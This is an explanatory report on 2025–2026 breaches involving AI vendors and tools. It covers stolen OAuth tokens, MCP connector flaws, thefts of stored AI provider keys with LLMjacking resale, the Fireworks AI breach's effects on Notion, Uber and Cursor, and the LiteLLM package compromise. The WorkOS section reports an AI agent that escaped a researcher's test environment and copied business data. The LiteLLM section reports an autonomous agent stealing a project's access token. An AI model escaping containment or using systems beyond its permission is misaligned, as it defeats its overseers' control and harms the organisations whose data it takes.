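In its statement, each company pointed to the other's part in the breach. Context.ai wrote that Vercel's settings appeared to let an employee grant these permissions in the company's Workspace. Vercel described a wider compromise of Context.ai's Google app that might affect hundreds of users at many organisations. Both points seem fair. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, so a review of its contracts wouldn't have found the connection. 3CX likewise had no contract with the maker of X_TRADER.

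Vercel's customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. They may have left API keys and database passwords unmarked, so Vercel told them to replace any they had left unmarked. It warned that deleting a project wouldn't help, because a stolen key would still work on the service that issued it. In Trunk's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026), one customer said it had replaced every credential stored with Vercel, marked sensitive or not.

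Vercel hasn't said how many customers lost secrets. It first contacted "a limited subset" of customers, then found a few more affected accounts. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket confirmed that nobody had altered the software packages Vercel publishes. Vercel closed the incident on October 16.

### Why an assistant holds so many tokens

Context.ai's tool needed access to other applications because it was meant to do work in them. Suppose Priya Nair, the invented engineer at Pellam, asks an AI assistant whether anyone has fixed a fault a customer reported. The assistant may need her mail to find the complaint, shared files to find the repair plan, and the code repository to see whether a colleague finished the repair. Priya approves a connection to each service, and the assistant's maker stores the tokens. A thief who copies the tokens can search all three services,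 and can send mail or change code if she allowed the assistant to do so.

Developers call these integrations connectors, and they used to write a separate connector for each combination of assistant and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, gives connectors a common format. The service's owner or a third party writes an MCP server, a program that lists the actions it offers, such as searching files or creating a task. The assistant picks an action and sends a request, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

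An MCP server usually needs a credential for the service behind it. If an outside company hosts the server, that company may also hold a token for Priya's account. Other servers run on the user's own computer and often read an API key from a settings file or environment variable. MCP makes it easier to add connections, so people will probably add more of them and have more credentials to protect.

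Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* (2026) argues that the Vercel incident was caused by the older practice of storing many users' long-lived tokens with broad permissions on one company's servers, not by a flaw in MCP or by prompt injection (tricking a model with malicious instructions). Arcade benefits from this argument because it sells software for managing what AI agents may access, but the statements from Vercel and Context.ai support the argument.

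### Faults and thefts in MCP services

A connector can also expose data without a theft. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server in May 2025. On June 4 it found a fault that could expose one customer's information to another customer's MCP users. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks and estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected. It had no stolen tokens to revoke and could stop the exposure by fixing its own software.

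A malicious server called postmark-mcp, which AI assistants could use to send email, copied messages without a stolen token, because users had given it their email to send. Someone unconnected with the email service Postmark published it on npm. The first 15 versions behaved normally, but in September 2025 the publisher added a line of code to secretly receive a copy of every email. Koi Security, which discovered the change, reported about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that some 300 organisations were using the package, based on a guess about how many downloads led to real use. Removing the package from npm left it running on computers that already had it.

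In June 2025, GitGuardian researchers used a flaw they had found at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, to obtain a credential that could control more than 3,000 hosted servers. Many of these servers handled users' API keys. Smithery fixed the flaw within days, and GitGuardian found no evidence that an attacker had used it.

### What Salesforce's new rules can stop

In early September 2025, weeks after the Drift thefts, Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting apps that their company hadn't installed (Salesforce, *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions*, 2025). This makes it harder for a caller posing as IT staff to persuade an employee to connect a malicious app. But apps that a company has already installed continue to work, so the change offers little protection when tokens are stolen from a trusted vendor.

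The later rules deal with stolen tokens more directly. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires four protections by May 11, 2026, in any vendor's app that more than two customers use. Salesforce can suspend apps that don't comply. Gainsight's old tokens and Klue's newly stolen ones show how much these protections could help.

| Required protection | Effect on tokens like Gainsight's | Effect on tokens like Klue's |
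|---|---|---|
| Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which ties an authorization code to the app that requested it | None, because the thief already has tokens | None, for the same reason |
| A new refresh token after each use | Old copies stop working | The thief must use the token before Klue does |
| Cancellation after 30 days without use | Unused tokens stop working | None, if the thief acts quickly |
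| Refreshing only from the vendor's approved addresses | Blocks a thief elsewhere | Blocks a thief elsewhere, but not code inside Klue's service |

The approved-address rule limits where an app can request a new access token, but not where someone can use one that Salesforce has already issued. Klue's attacker collected access tokens as well as refresh tokens, and could have used the access tokens from unapproved addresses until they expired.

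The Klue theft happened a month after the deadline, but it doesn't clearly show whether the rules work. Klue's summary doesn't mention whether its app had the four protections, and other vendors were still adding them. Lightico, which also connects to Salesforce, scheduled its changes for June 23 and described that date as ahead of the deadline. Docusign (2026) was still introducing the protections in early August.

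*Salesforce Security Roadmap 2026* (Bassett, 2026) describes further changes, including compulsory multi-factor login for employees and an extra identity check before they export reports. These protect against misuse of an employee's login, which a thief with an app's token doesn't need. Since April, Salesforce has also blocked users who connect through anonymising networks. If the block also covers apps, it might have stopped the Drift attackers, who mostly used Tor.

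Detection seems to have improved, though three cases are too few to establish a trend. The Drift attackers took data for at least ten days. Salesforce cancelled the Gainsight tokens after they had been in use for about three days, but nobody reported noticing the bulk test of those tokens four weeks earlier. Salesforce warned Klue the day after its tokens were stolen. Microsoft found that ordinary login monitoring often misses this kind of theft. It now offers alerts when a connected Salesforce app uses a new address, but customers need Salesforce's event-monitoring product to get them.

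The new rules probably make old tokens much less useful and give thieves less time. They offer less protection against an intruder inside a vendor's live systems, and Salesforce can't impose them on Google accounts like the one at Vercel. Faster detection also has limits, because the main theft from Cloudflare took less than four minutes.

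## Services that store customers' AI provider keys

During 2026 attackers broke into a series of vendors that stored their customers' keys to paid AI models. A thief can use or sell such a key immediately, whereas someone who steals sales records through a Salesforce token still has to find something valuable in them.

### Why vendors keep the keys

Suppose Priya Nair, the invented engineer at Pellam, wants to know whether new instructions make its overdue-rent letters clearer. An evaluation platform can draft and score 200 sample letters while she sleeps, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it needs Pellam's key for each provider.

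A model router needs the same keys to pass requests on, and a hosting service stores them in Pellam's environment variables.

OpenCode, a popular AI coding agent, offers an optional service called Console, where a team saves its provider keys once to share them. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains that Console adds the right key to each developer's requests, so the developers never see it. This is safer than giving every developer a copy, unless someone breaks into Console.

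Vendors often encrypt stored keys, but their software has to decrypt a key before using it. Encryption therefore gives little protection against an attacker who controls that software, as at CircleCI and Klue, or who has an internal credential that can request decrypted values.

Intrusions at two hosting services in October 2026 put customers' stored keys at risk. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an intruder may have accessed encrypted environment variables at Railway and obtained some of them decrypted. At Zeabur, an attacker used the company's leaked credentials to read about 3.2 million variable records from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired and had not changed since January 2024. The company had replaced other credentials after a breach in August but missed these tokens.

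### What each vendor confirmed

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, including Fireworks AI, and had added three more by November 3. They found no single flaw or supplier that linked the attacks, but the attackers in the public reports had a common target, stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

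Some of the main disclosures establish more than others. This table is based on each vendor's early statements, except for WorkOS, which published a fuller account on November 6.

| Vendor | First told customers (2026) | What the vendor confirmed | What was possible or reported by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braintrust | May 5 | An intruder in a cloud account, and one customer affected | Theft of other customers' AI keys; unusual AI usage at three more customers |
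| OpenCode Console | October 17 | An intruder in an old system | Exposure of AI keys saved by 1.4% of Console users |
| Northflank | October 30 | A security incident | Decryption of all environment variables; misuse of several customers' AI keys |
| Trigger.dev | November 1 | Access to some organisations' environment variables | Theft of any AI keys stored there |
| WorkOS | November 2 | Copying of sales and support data | No reported exposure of AI keys |

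Braintrust, which runs an evaluation platform, discovered an intrusion on May 4 after someone reported suspicious behaviour. The attackers had entered an Amazon cloud account that probably gave them access to customers' AI provider keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust warned the administrators of every organisation that had stored a key with it and recommended replacing all the stored keys.

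The single confirmed customer probably doesn't indicate how many keys the attackers copied. A thief may not use a key immediately, and Braintrust, like CircleCI, may not be able to see what happens on other companies' systems. Braintrust was still investigating the three other customers' reports on May 9, when *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) described the breach. Jaime Blasco, an executive at another security company, told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had likely stored keys for companies such as Box, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe. Those companies may have been exposed, but his statement doesn't show that they were.

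The intruder at OpenCode reached a system that the company was already shutting down, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026). OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning. It hasn't said how many Console users make up the affected 1.4%, and the number can't be worked out from the roughly 13 million monthly users its chief executive claimed in July, because that figure covers all of OpenCode. Users who had saved keys only in the OpenCode app on their own computers were not exposed.

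By October 19, OpenCode had not said that anyone copied or used a key, but some users had reported charges they didn't recognise. One reported $281 on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key, and another reported losing $1,700. The breach is the most likely explanation because several such reports came within days of OpenCode's warning, though the users could have lost the keys in some other way.

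Northflank, another hosting service, received an alert from the security company Wiz at 11:43 UTC on October 30. Just over two hours later it told customers, "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted." TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach* reconstructs this timeline from Northflank's status page. Northflank said that by 15:12 several customers had confirmed that someone was using their AI keys. The evidence for this misuse is stronger than the evidence for decryption, which Northflank only told customers to assume. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), Northflank hadn't disclosed as of November 1 how the attackers got in or how many customers were affected.

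Trigger.dev runs background tasks and AI agents for developers. The company's chief technology officer, Allam (2026), confirmed in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had gained access to environment variables at "a subset of organizations". Allam didn't mention AI keys, but some customers had probably stored them in those variables, since an AI agent needs a key to call a model. The disclosure is not evidence that anyone misused one.

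*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped WorkOS, a login vendor that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, with Northflank and Trigger.dev, but WorkOS reported no theft of AI keys. In its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS said it had found no evidence of access to its live login services. Four days later, in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), it identified the intruder as an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The agent had found an internal sales tool that was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential. It copied business contacts, along with summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support conversations.

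An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, so the explanation is well supported. But the assurance that the data was deleted and never shared seems to depend on the researcher's word.

### From a stolen key to a cheap subscription

LLMjacking is the theft of access to paid AI models, for use or resale at the victim's expense. LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The name follows "cryptojacking", the older crime of breaking into other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a security company, dates the first published cases to mid-2024. By November 2, 2026, when Google and Mandiant published *The Rise of LLMJacking*, some groups were specialising in stealing access and others in reselling it.

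Thieves can get keys without breaking into a vendor. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarises Google's account of one group that collected keys from public GitHub code and another that set up a fake sign-up page where people pasted in their tokens. In several incidents, attackers stole ordinary cloud keys and used them to switch on Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Gemini API, which give access to AI models, running up bills for services the victims had never used. A vendor that stores a customer's cloud key with wide permissions may therefore be storing access to AI models without realising it.

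The thief then tests the keys. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a request for one token of output costs almost nothing but shows whether the key works. One group tested its stolen keys this way, and Google said the victim's detection tools missed the tests.

Read and McCarthy traced what happened to two business customers' keys that they link to one of the October vendor breaches:

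1. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request. It asked for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then for Opus 5.5, which worked.
2. Over the next few days each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day. The requests on the two keys arrived about a minute apart, which suggests that one program was checking that both still worked.
3. Four days after the first test, someone used dozens of internet addresses to try one of the keys on models from many different companies.
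4. A few hours later, heavy use of that key began. It received about 800,000 requests over 30 hours, and about 90% of them succeeded. The traffic ended when the key was dealt with.

The delay before heavy use may have been the time it took to find a buyer, though the traffic alone can't show this.

Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers". A subscriber sends a prompt to the mixer's server, which adds a stolen key, forwards the request to the AI provider and returns the answer. The provider receives a valid key and charges the key's owner. A mixer has many keys, so it can probably switch to another when one stops working. Like any model router, it can also read what its subscribers send.

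One such service, Jet Night, sold "unlimited" access for about $60 a month, and Google believes it ran on stolen keys. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), reports Google's estimate that Jet Night was responsible for nearly $1 million in charges to one victim. A reseller would need to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in $1 million, so the victim's loss may have been many times what the criminals earned.

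Some of the demand for stolen keys may come from companies building rival models. In distillation, a developer collects large numbers of answers from one model and uses them to train another. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in September that AI labs doing this had accessed its models partly through stolen API keys. OpenCode described its breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack" but didn't explain the connection or say who was responsible.

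### What an hour of stolen use costs

Google reported charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). These are extreme cases, and most individual losses reported after the OpenCode breach were in the hundreds of dollars. But a single stolen key can plausibly run up charges of about $4,200 an hour, which is enough to reach $100,000 in a day.

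The key with 800,000 requests gives a realistic rate of use. If the requests were spread over 30 hours and 90% succeeded, the key averaged 24,000 successful requests an hour. Suppose the model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These prices are invented, and real ones vary by model.

| Type of request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of one request | Cost of 24,000 requests (one hour) |
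|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 1,000 | 500 | $0.0175 | $420 |
| Question with long files attached | 30,000 | 1,000 | $0.175 | $4,200 |

The longer request costs ten times as much, mainly because it has more input. Requests from coding agents are often long because they include files and earlier conversation. Counting requests can therefore miss an expensive theft. If Pellam normally sends 24,000 short requests an hour, a thief who adds 2,400 long ones an hour increases the number of requests by 10% but doubles the bill.

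### Who pays, and who can stop it

The provider initially charges the key's owner, but it may later waive some of the bill, or the vendor that lost the key may agree to cover it. Google's figures are for charges, so they don't show how much the victims finally paid.

Each party can argue that another should pay for the unauthorised use. The provider can argue that it processed the requests and that each came with a valid key. The owner can reply that the provider was best placed to notice unusual activity. The two keys that Read and McCarthy traced had mostly been used from the breached vendor's servers, but the first unauthorised requests came from a home internet address. A new address is weak evidence of theft on its own, because companies change hosts and engineers work from home. A provider that blocked every key used from a new address would cut off many paying customers.

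It seems fairest to charge the vendor whose security failed, but Pellam may struggle to prove which vendor that was if it saved the same key with an evaluation platform, a router and a host. The Hacker News recommends giving each tool its own key, which would make the source of a leak easier to trace.

AI providers sometimes detect the theft before the service that stored the keys. In November, an AI provider noticed unusual activity connected with Opik, Comet's evaluation platform, and alerted Comet. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* that an intruder had used an idle account to get 29 keys. Google advises customers to watch for similar signs in their own accounts, including tiny test requests and AI services that someone has suddenly switched on.

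To stop a thief from using a stolen key, the owner normally has to revoke it in their account with the provider, which then refuses any request that uses it. Deleting the key from OpenCode Console doesn't revoke it. A spending limit set in Console doesn't help either, because a thief with a copy of the key can send requests straight to the provider.

Revoking a key also stops the owner's products from using it. The security company Safeguard, whose advice Poireault summarises, told OpenCode users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, while The Hacker News put revocation first. Safeguard's order avoids an interruption, but it could be expensive if a thief is already running up charges of thousands of dollars an hour. If a key shows no heavy use yet, the owner may have time to create the replacement first. In the case that Read and McCarthy followed, replacing the key within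 three days of the theft would have prevented nearly all the unauthorised use.

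## The 2026 Fireworks AI breach and its effects on Cursor, Notion and Uber

The breach of Fireworks AI began like the other thefts of stored keys in October 2026. Its consequences were more varied because Fireworks also held customers' files and had access to storage that customers had set up for it. Notion lost chat transcripts, and Uber lost images of drivers' licences. At Cursor, the code editor, an attacker started with a storage key and worked through the company's internal tools until they could send its users a malicious program.

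### Two intrusions in October

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company reported that an intruder had read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had put API keys and tokens in those variables for evaluation jobs. Fireworks said it had no evidence at that time that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

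The second intrusion came through one of Fireworks's vendors, a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. Attackers broke into the provider on October 23 and used it to enter Fireworks's development machines the next day. Greig quotes Fireworks as saying that the attackers ran "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". The reports don't explain what this computing job did. The development machines seem to have either held customers' data or had access to it.

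Fireworks described wider losses in an updated bulletin on November 9. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* ("Fireworks AI updates its security incident notice"), lists among them addresses, invoices, account balances, usage records, and the names and descriptions of items in customers' accounts. The attackers couldn't take card numbers because Fireworks doesn't store them. From a smaller set of accounts, they took secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights (the numbers a model learns during training).

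The second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, attributes that figure to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The number of files is a poor guide to how many companies lost data, because one customer can have thousands of files. Fireworks has said only that the breach affected a "limited number" of accounts, which could still mean hundreds because it has more than 10,000 customers.

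Fireworks blames a criminal group that resells access to AI models. Reports differ on whether it blames the same group for both intrusions. Greig and 杨 describe them as parts of one campaign, but Claims Journal reports that the evidence linked the group to the early October incident and that Fireworks didn't say who was behind the later one. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that outsiders can't check Fireworks's attribution.

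The company hired Unit 42, the investigators at Palo Alto Networks, and reported the breach to the police. As of November 15 it had not explained how the attackers first got its internal credentials.

### What zero data retention left out

According to the November bulletin, Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had obtained customers' prompts or the models' answers from its inference service. Yet Notion lost chat transcripts, which consist of prompts and answers. Both can be true because Fireworks handles live requests differently from files that customers upload.

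Under zero data retention, a provider doesn't save a request after answering it. 杨 reports that Fireworks applies this by default to its inference service, its Training SDK and a product called Nexus. If Pellam, the invented letter-drafting assistant, used the inference service, Fireworks would keep neither a Tenbury employee's request nor the letter the model returned.

Suppose that a month later Pellam wants to know how many of its last 50,000 conversations were about unpaid rent. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so Pellam can upload the conversations in a file and have a model label them overnight, which is called a batch job. The provider has to store the file at least until the job has run and save the results for Pellam to collect. The file may contain the letter from the first example. The provider kept no copy when it wrote that letter, but it would now have one because Pellam sent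 it back to be labelled.

Notion used Fireworks both to run open AI models for live requests and to run the classification jobs behind Insights, its AI-usage feature. The stolen transcripts came from Insights, and Notion says the incident affected none of its other features. The transcripts were therefore probably in a stored dataset, though neither company has described exactly how Fireworks kept them. Fireworks's response also suggests that it was worried about stored files. It temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch and training jobs, but left the Training SDK running.

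| What a customer gives an inference provider | Whether the provider stores it | What happened in the Fireworks breach |
|---|---|---|
| Live prompts | No, under zero data retention | Fireworks found no evidence of exposure |
| Files for batch or training jobs | Yes, at least until the job ends | Attackers took datasets from some accounts |
| Keys for evaluation jobs | Yes | Attackers read the keys in some accounts |
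| A model in training | Yes | Attackers took unfinished weights from some accounts |
| A key to the customer's own storage | Yes | An attacker copied Cursor's agent traces |

Zero data retention also cannot stop an attacker who controls the machine running the model from copying prompts as they arrive. Deleting prompts afterwards only protects them from someone who breaks in later. Fireworks's finding that live traffic was unaffected therefore depends on its investigation as well as its retention policy, and on November 9 the company said it might still discover further effects.

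A provider can truthfully tell a customer that it has a zero data retention policy and still store years of that customer's conversations, if the policy doesn't cover every service the customer uses. The customer would learn more by asking which of those services the policy covers.

### Notion's transcripts

On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of Notion's data. Notion checked and found only artificial test data. It had nevertheless disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on November 4 it deleted everything it had stored there.

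Two days after the deletion, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data after all. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on November 8. Notion found the transcripts in it and contacted the affected customers on November 9, 16 days after the second Fireworks intrusion and 34 days after Fireworks discovered the first. The deletion reduced what a later intruder could find, but it didn't affect the copies the attackers already had.

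Notion says the incident affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep documents, but hasn't said how many. For the vast majority of those workspaces, it describes the chats as "unattributable", meaning they had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. Those chats also didn't include the results of tool calls, such as text the assistant had looked up elsewhere.

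Notion acknowledges that nothing connects a chat to a customer "beyond what's in the chat transcript itself", but people often put a lot of identifying information in their chats. For example, if a Tenbury employee typed a tenant's name and address into a request for a letter, anyone reading the transcript could identify the tenant and probably the agency.

Notion also let affected customers review their own exposed chats inside their workspaces. It must therefore have matched even the unlabelled transcripts to customers, presumably by comparing them with its own records. A thief without those records would have to read the chats for clues, which makes it much harder to search the stolen data for a particular company unless the company's name appears in the text.

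### Uber's driver data

Uber had much more sensitive records at Fireworks. The stolen data included images of drivers' licences, with licence numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth, according to HotHardware's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026).

Uber told Iowa's attorney general that the attackers accessed the data on October 7. Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials on October 6 but didn't tell Uber until October 9. Uber then cut its data connections with Fireworks. If both companies' dates are right, an immediate warning to every customer might have let Uber cut those connections before the theft. But Fireworks may not have known on October 6 which customers were at risk, and warning everyone at the first sign of trouble would cause some false alarms.

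*Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Sriram, 2026) gives the later dates from Uber's notice to Californian drivers. Uber's investigation established on October 13 that the attackers had accessed drivers' personal information, and the notice is dated four weeks later, November 10.

Early news reports gave a figure for Uber that was far too low. Uber hadn't announced a total, so journalists added up the counts in the first state filings they found: 3,430 people in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island, or 7,870 altogether. The Next Web's *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (2026) warned that the total would probably rise, since Uber had also notified people in California and Illinois without giving a count. *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (BeauHD, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that found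 the full number in Uber's filing with Oregon: 149,346, about 19 times the earlier sum. The Iowa filing gives the same national total and counts 2,999 people in Iowa.

Uber had set up alerts to detect unauthorised access to the cloud environment that Fireworks used. The attackers used Fireworks's own credentials, so in Uber's words "no alerts were triggered". The alerts evidently could not distinguish Fireworks from anyone else using those credentials. Salesforce had the same problem in 2025, when thieves used Drift's tokens.

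An alert for unusual behaviour, such as a large download or a login from an unfamiliar address, might have worked better. Download size may be a poor warning sign here, though, because an AI company processing a collection of images would normally read thousands of them at once. Uber hasn't said whether the attackers' requests looked different from ordinary ones.

It isn't clear where the licence images were stored. David, citing Uber's notice, describes a cloud storage environment that Uber built for Fireworks, while Sriram reports that the attackers accessed Uber's account with the provider. If David is right, Fireworks's policy on retaining requests didn't affect this data, because Uber stored it and Fireworks had permission to read it.

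Uber also hasn't explained why an inference provider needed driving licences. Uber may have been using a model to read or check drivers' documents, or testing one for that purpose. A live check could need each new driver's real licence, but it's less clear why about 149,000 of them would need to stay available afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny, an Uber spokesperson confirmed only that Fireworks "had access to some Uber data".

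Uber said it had not identified any misuse of the data. It offered affected drivers free credit monitoring and fraud assistance, with 90 days from the date of their letter to enrol. Drivers whose letters were dated November 10 have until February 8, 2027. A thief could still use the data after that, because drivers can't change their dates of birth the way Cursor could replace its keys.

### From one storage key to Cursor's marketplace

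In Cursor's case the attacker used what they stole to break into further systems. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, describes this sequence:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, an online folder that it used to share data with the company. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.
2. The bucket contained coding-agent traces. A few included credentials that Cursor had failed to redact, or blank out, and the attacker used these to enter some of the outside online tools that Cursor's staff use.
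3. From those tools the attacker took archived source code, customer support data, emails, contact details, usage figures and summaries of some agent conversations. They also took credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
4. On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for code editors, in the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace.

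The key from step 1 allowed its holder to read the bucket but not to change anything in it. This sensible restriction would have been enough if the files had contained only data, but they also contained other keys, and it couldn't limit the use of those.

Agent traces are particularly likely to contain secrets. Suppose Priya Nair, the invented engineer at Pellam, asks a coding agent to find out why file uploads are failing. The agent opens the program's settings, runs a test and reads the error message. A trace records each step so that developers can study or train the agent later. If the settings file contains the password for Pellam's storage, the password is now in the trace, although Priya never typed it and may not know that the agent read it.

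Software can find and remove keys in recognisable formats, but a database password can look like any other word, so it is easier to miss. The traces were mostly from 2025, so some credentials had probably gone unchanged for at least ten months when the attacker tried them.

The stolen data included traces from fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users. All of these traces came from sessions with Privacy Mode off, where Cursor had permission to use the data for training. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, but those credentials gave the attacker a route into Cursor's own tools, possibly because Cursor's engineers use the product themselves and had sessions in the stolen data. Cursor hasn't said whose credentials they were.

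Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion, though the company hasn't said when. Cursor deactivated the key it had given Fireworks and began replacing credentials. It also switched off more internal services than the evidence required, which temporarily disrupted some product features. The attacker could still reach the extension cache on October 29. The last activity Cursor saw was an attempt on November 1, which it blocked.

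Cursor accepted part of the responsibility, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". That seems right, because although Fireworks lost the first key, it had no control over what Cursor left in the traces or which of Cursor's tools those credentials would give access to. Cursor has since moved all its model requests away from Fireworks, cut off Fireworks' access to shared datasets, restricted where some of its own credentials work and started scanning its code for secrets.

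### What the extension tried to do

The malicious extension was in Cursor's marketplace from about 2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time on October 29, just over 11 hours. Cursor normally gets extensions from a public registry called Open VSX and caches copies of them. The attacker changed only the cached copies, so the version on Open VSX was still clean.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension first collected details such as the computer's name, the username, the public IP address and the names of environment variables, but not their values. It sent these details to the attacker's server.

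The extension then tried to create permanent access through SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the computer's list of accepted keys and tried to turn on the SSH service. It also tried to open a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could log in. Such a connection, called a reverse tunnel, can get around firewalls that block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. If the connection failed, scripts on the computer retried about once a minute.

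The attacker could not have logged in to most computers, because turning on the SSH service needs administrator rights, which the extension usually didn't have. Cursor also found errors in the malicious code. The hosting company then took the attacker's server offline. But the key and the scripts could stay behind after someone uninstalled the extension, so Cursor published programs to remove them. Users could check whether they were affected by searching their accepted SSH keys for one labelled "svc-telemetry".

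At most 5,000 users requested the cached versions on October 29 and may have received the malicious build. Like the figure of 18,000 SolarWinds customers, this is a count of potential recipients. Cursor hasn't reported how many computers the attacker entered. In its first notice, Cursor described up to 5,000 users as "affected", but in a later update it said they had "potentially received" the extension.

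The first notice was also incomplete. It named version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected, but the November update added 2.1.312. A user who had installed 2.1.312 and checked only the version number might have believed for two weeks that their computer was safe, unless Cursor had contacted them directly.

Cursor says the attacker never reached the separate system it uses to release its app, or the keys it uses to sign releases. With that access, the attacker might have been able to send malicious code to everyone who updated the editor. Privacy Mode kept users' prompts and code out of the stolen traces, but people who used it could still have downloaded the altered extension.

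### Whether one intrusion explains all three losses

Uber, Notion and Cursor all trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Uber's loss must belong to the earlier period because it happened on October 7, more than two weeks before attackers entered Fireworks through its cloud provider.

Notion hasn't said when the attackers took its transcripts. Fireworks first contacted Notion on November 2, which might suggest the theft happened during the second intrusion, but Fireworks was still discovering the effects of the first. In its update, Cursor doesn't say when the attacker copied the traces or which intrusion exposed its key.

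Different people may have carried out different steps. Reselling access to AI models is a plausible reason for stealing keys from evaluation jobs, but it doesn't obviously explain the theft of driving licences. The malicious extension could fit that motive, because programmers' computers often contain API keys, though it could equally be the work of someone who bought or received the stolen data. No group had claimed responsibility for the Fireworks thefts as of November 15, according to The Next Web.

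The date Cursor's key was stolen matters most for judging how Cursor and Fireworks responded. If Fireworks lost the key in the intrusion it discovered on October 6, the companies had 23 days to cancel it and search the traces for secrets before the extension appeared. If the attackers took the key on October 24, the companies had only five days.

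## Malicious releases of AI software packages

Developers build AI products largely from packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in public registries. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code inside many companies at once, much as the altered Claude Code extension ran code on Cursor users' computers. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to many AI providers in one format.

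### How a new version gets in

Suppose Pellam, the invented letter-drafting assistant, uses an agent framework that depends on LiteLLM. Pellam's engineer, Priya Nair, chose the framework but has never heard of LiteLLM. At each build, Pellam's CI server installs every package the program needs, including the newest version of LiteLLM if nobody has specified another. A version that an attacker published ten minutes ago can then run in the same environment as Pellam's cloud and AI keys before anyone at Pellam has looked at it.

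To publish a malicious version of a package, an attacker needs a maintainer's account or a credential from the system that builds and releases the package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how malware in one package steals publishing tokens from the developers who install it, and how the attackers then use those tokens to alter more packages.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program from the company Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives most of this sequence:

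1. In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured GitHub workflow and took a powerful access token from the Trivy project.
2. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, and later said the attacker might have seen the new ones.
3. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also altered Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step that other projects add to their builds. The group moved 76 of the action's 77 version labels to malicious code, so a build that asked for an old, trusted version got the new code.
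4. LiteLLM's build system installed the malicious Trivy to check LiteLLM for flaws. Trivy copied the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its releases.
5. On March 24, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

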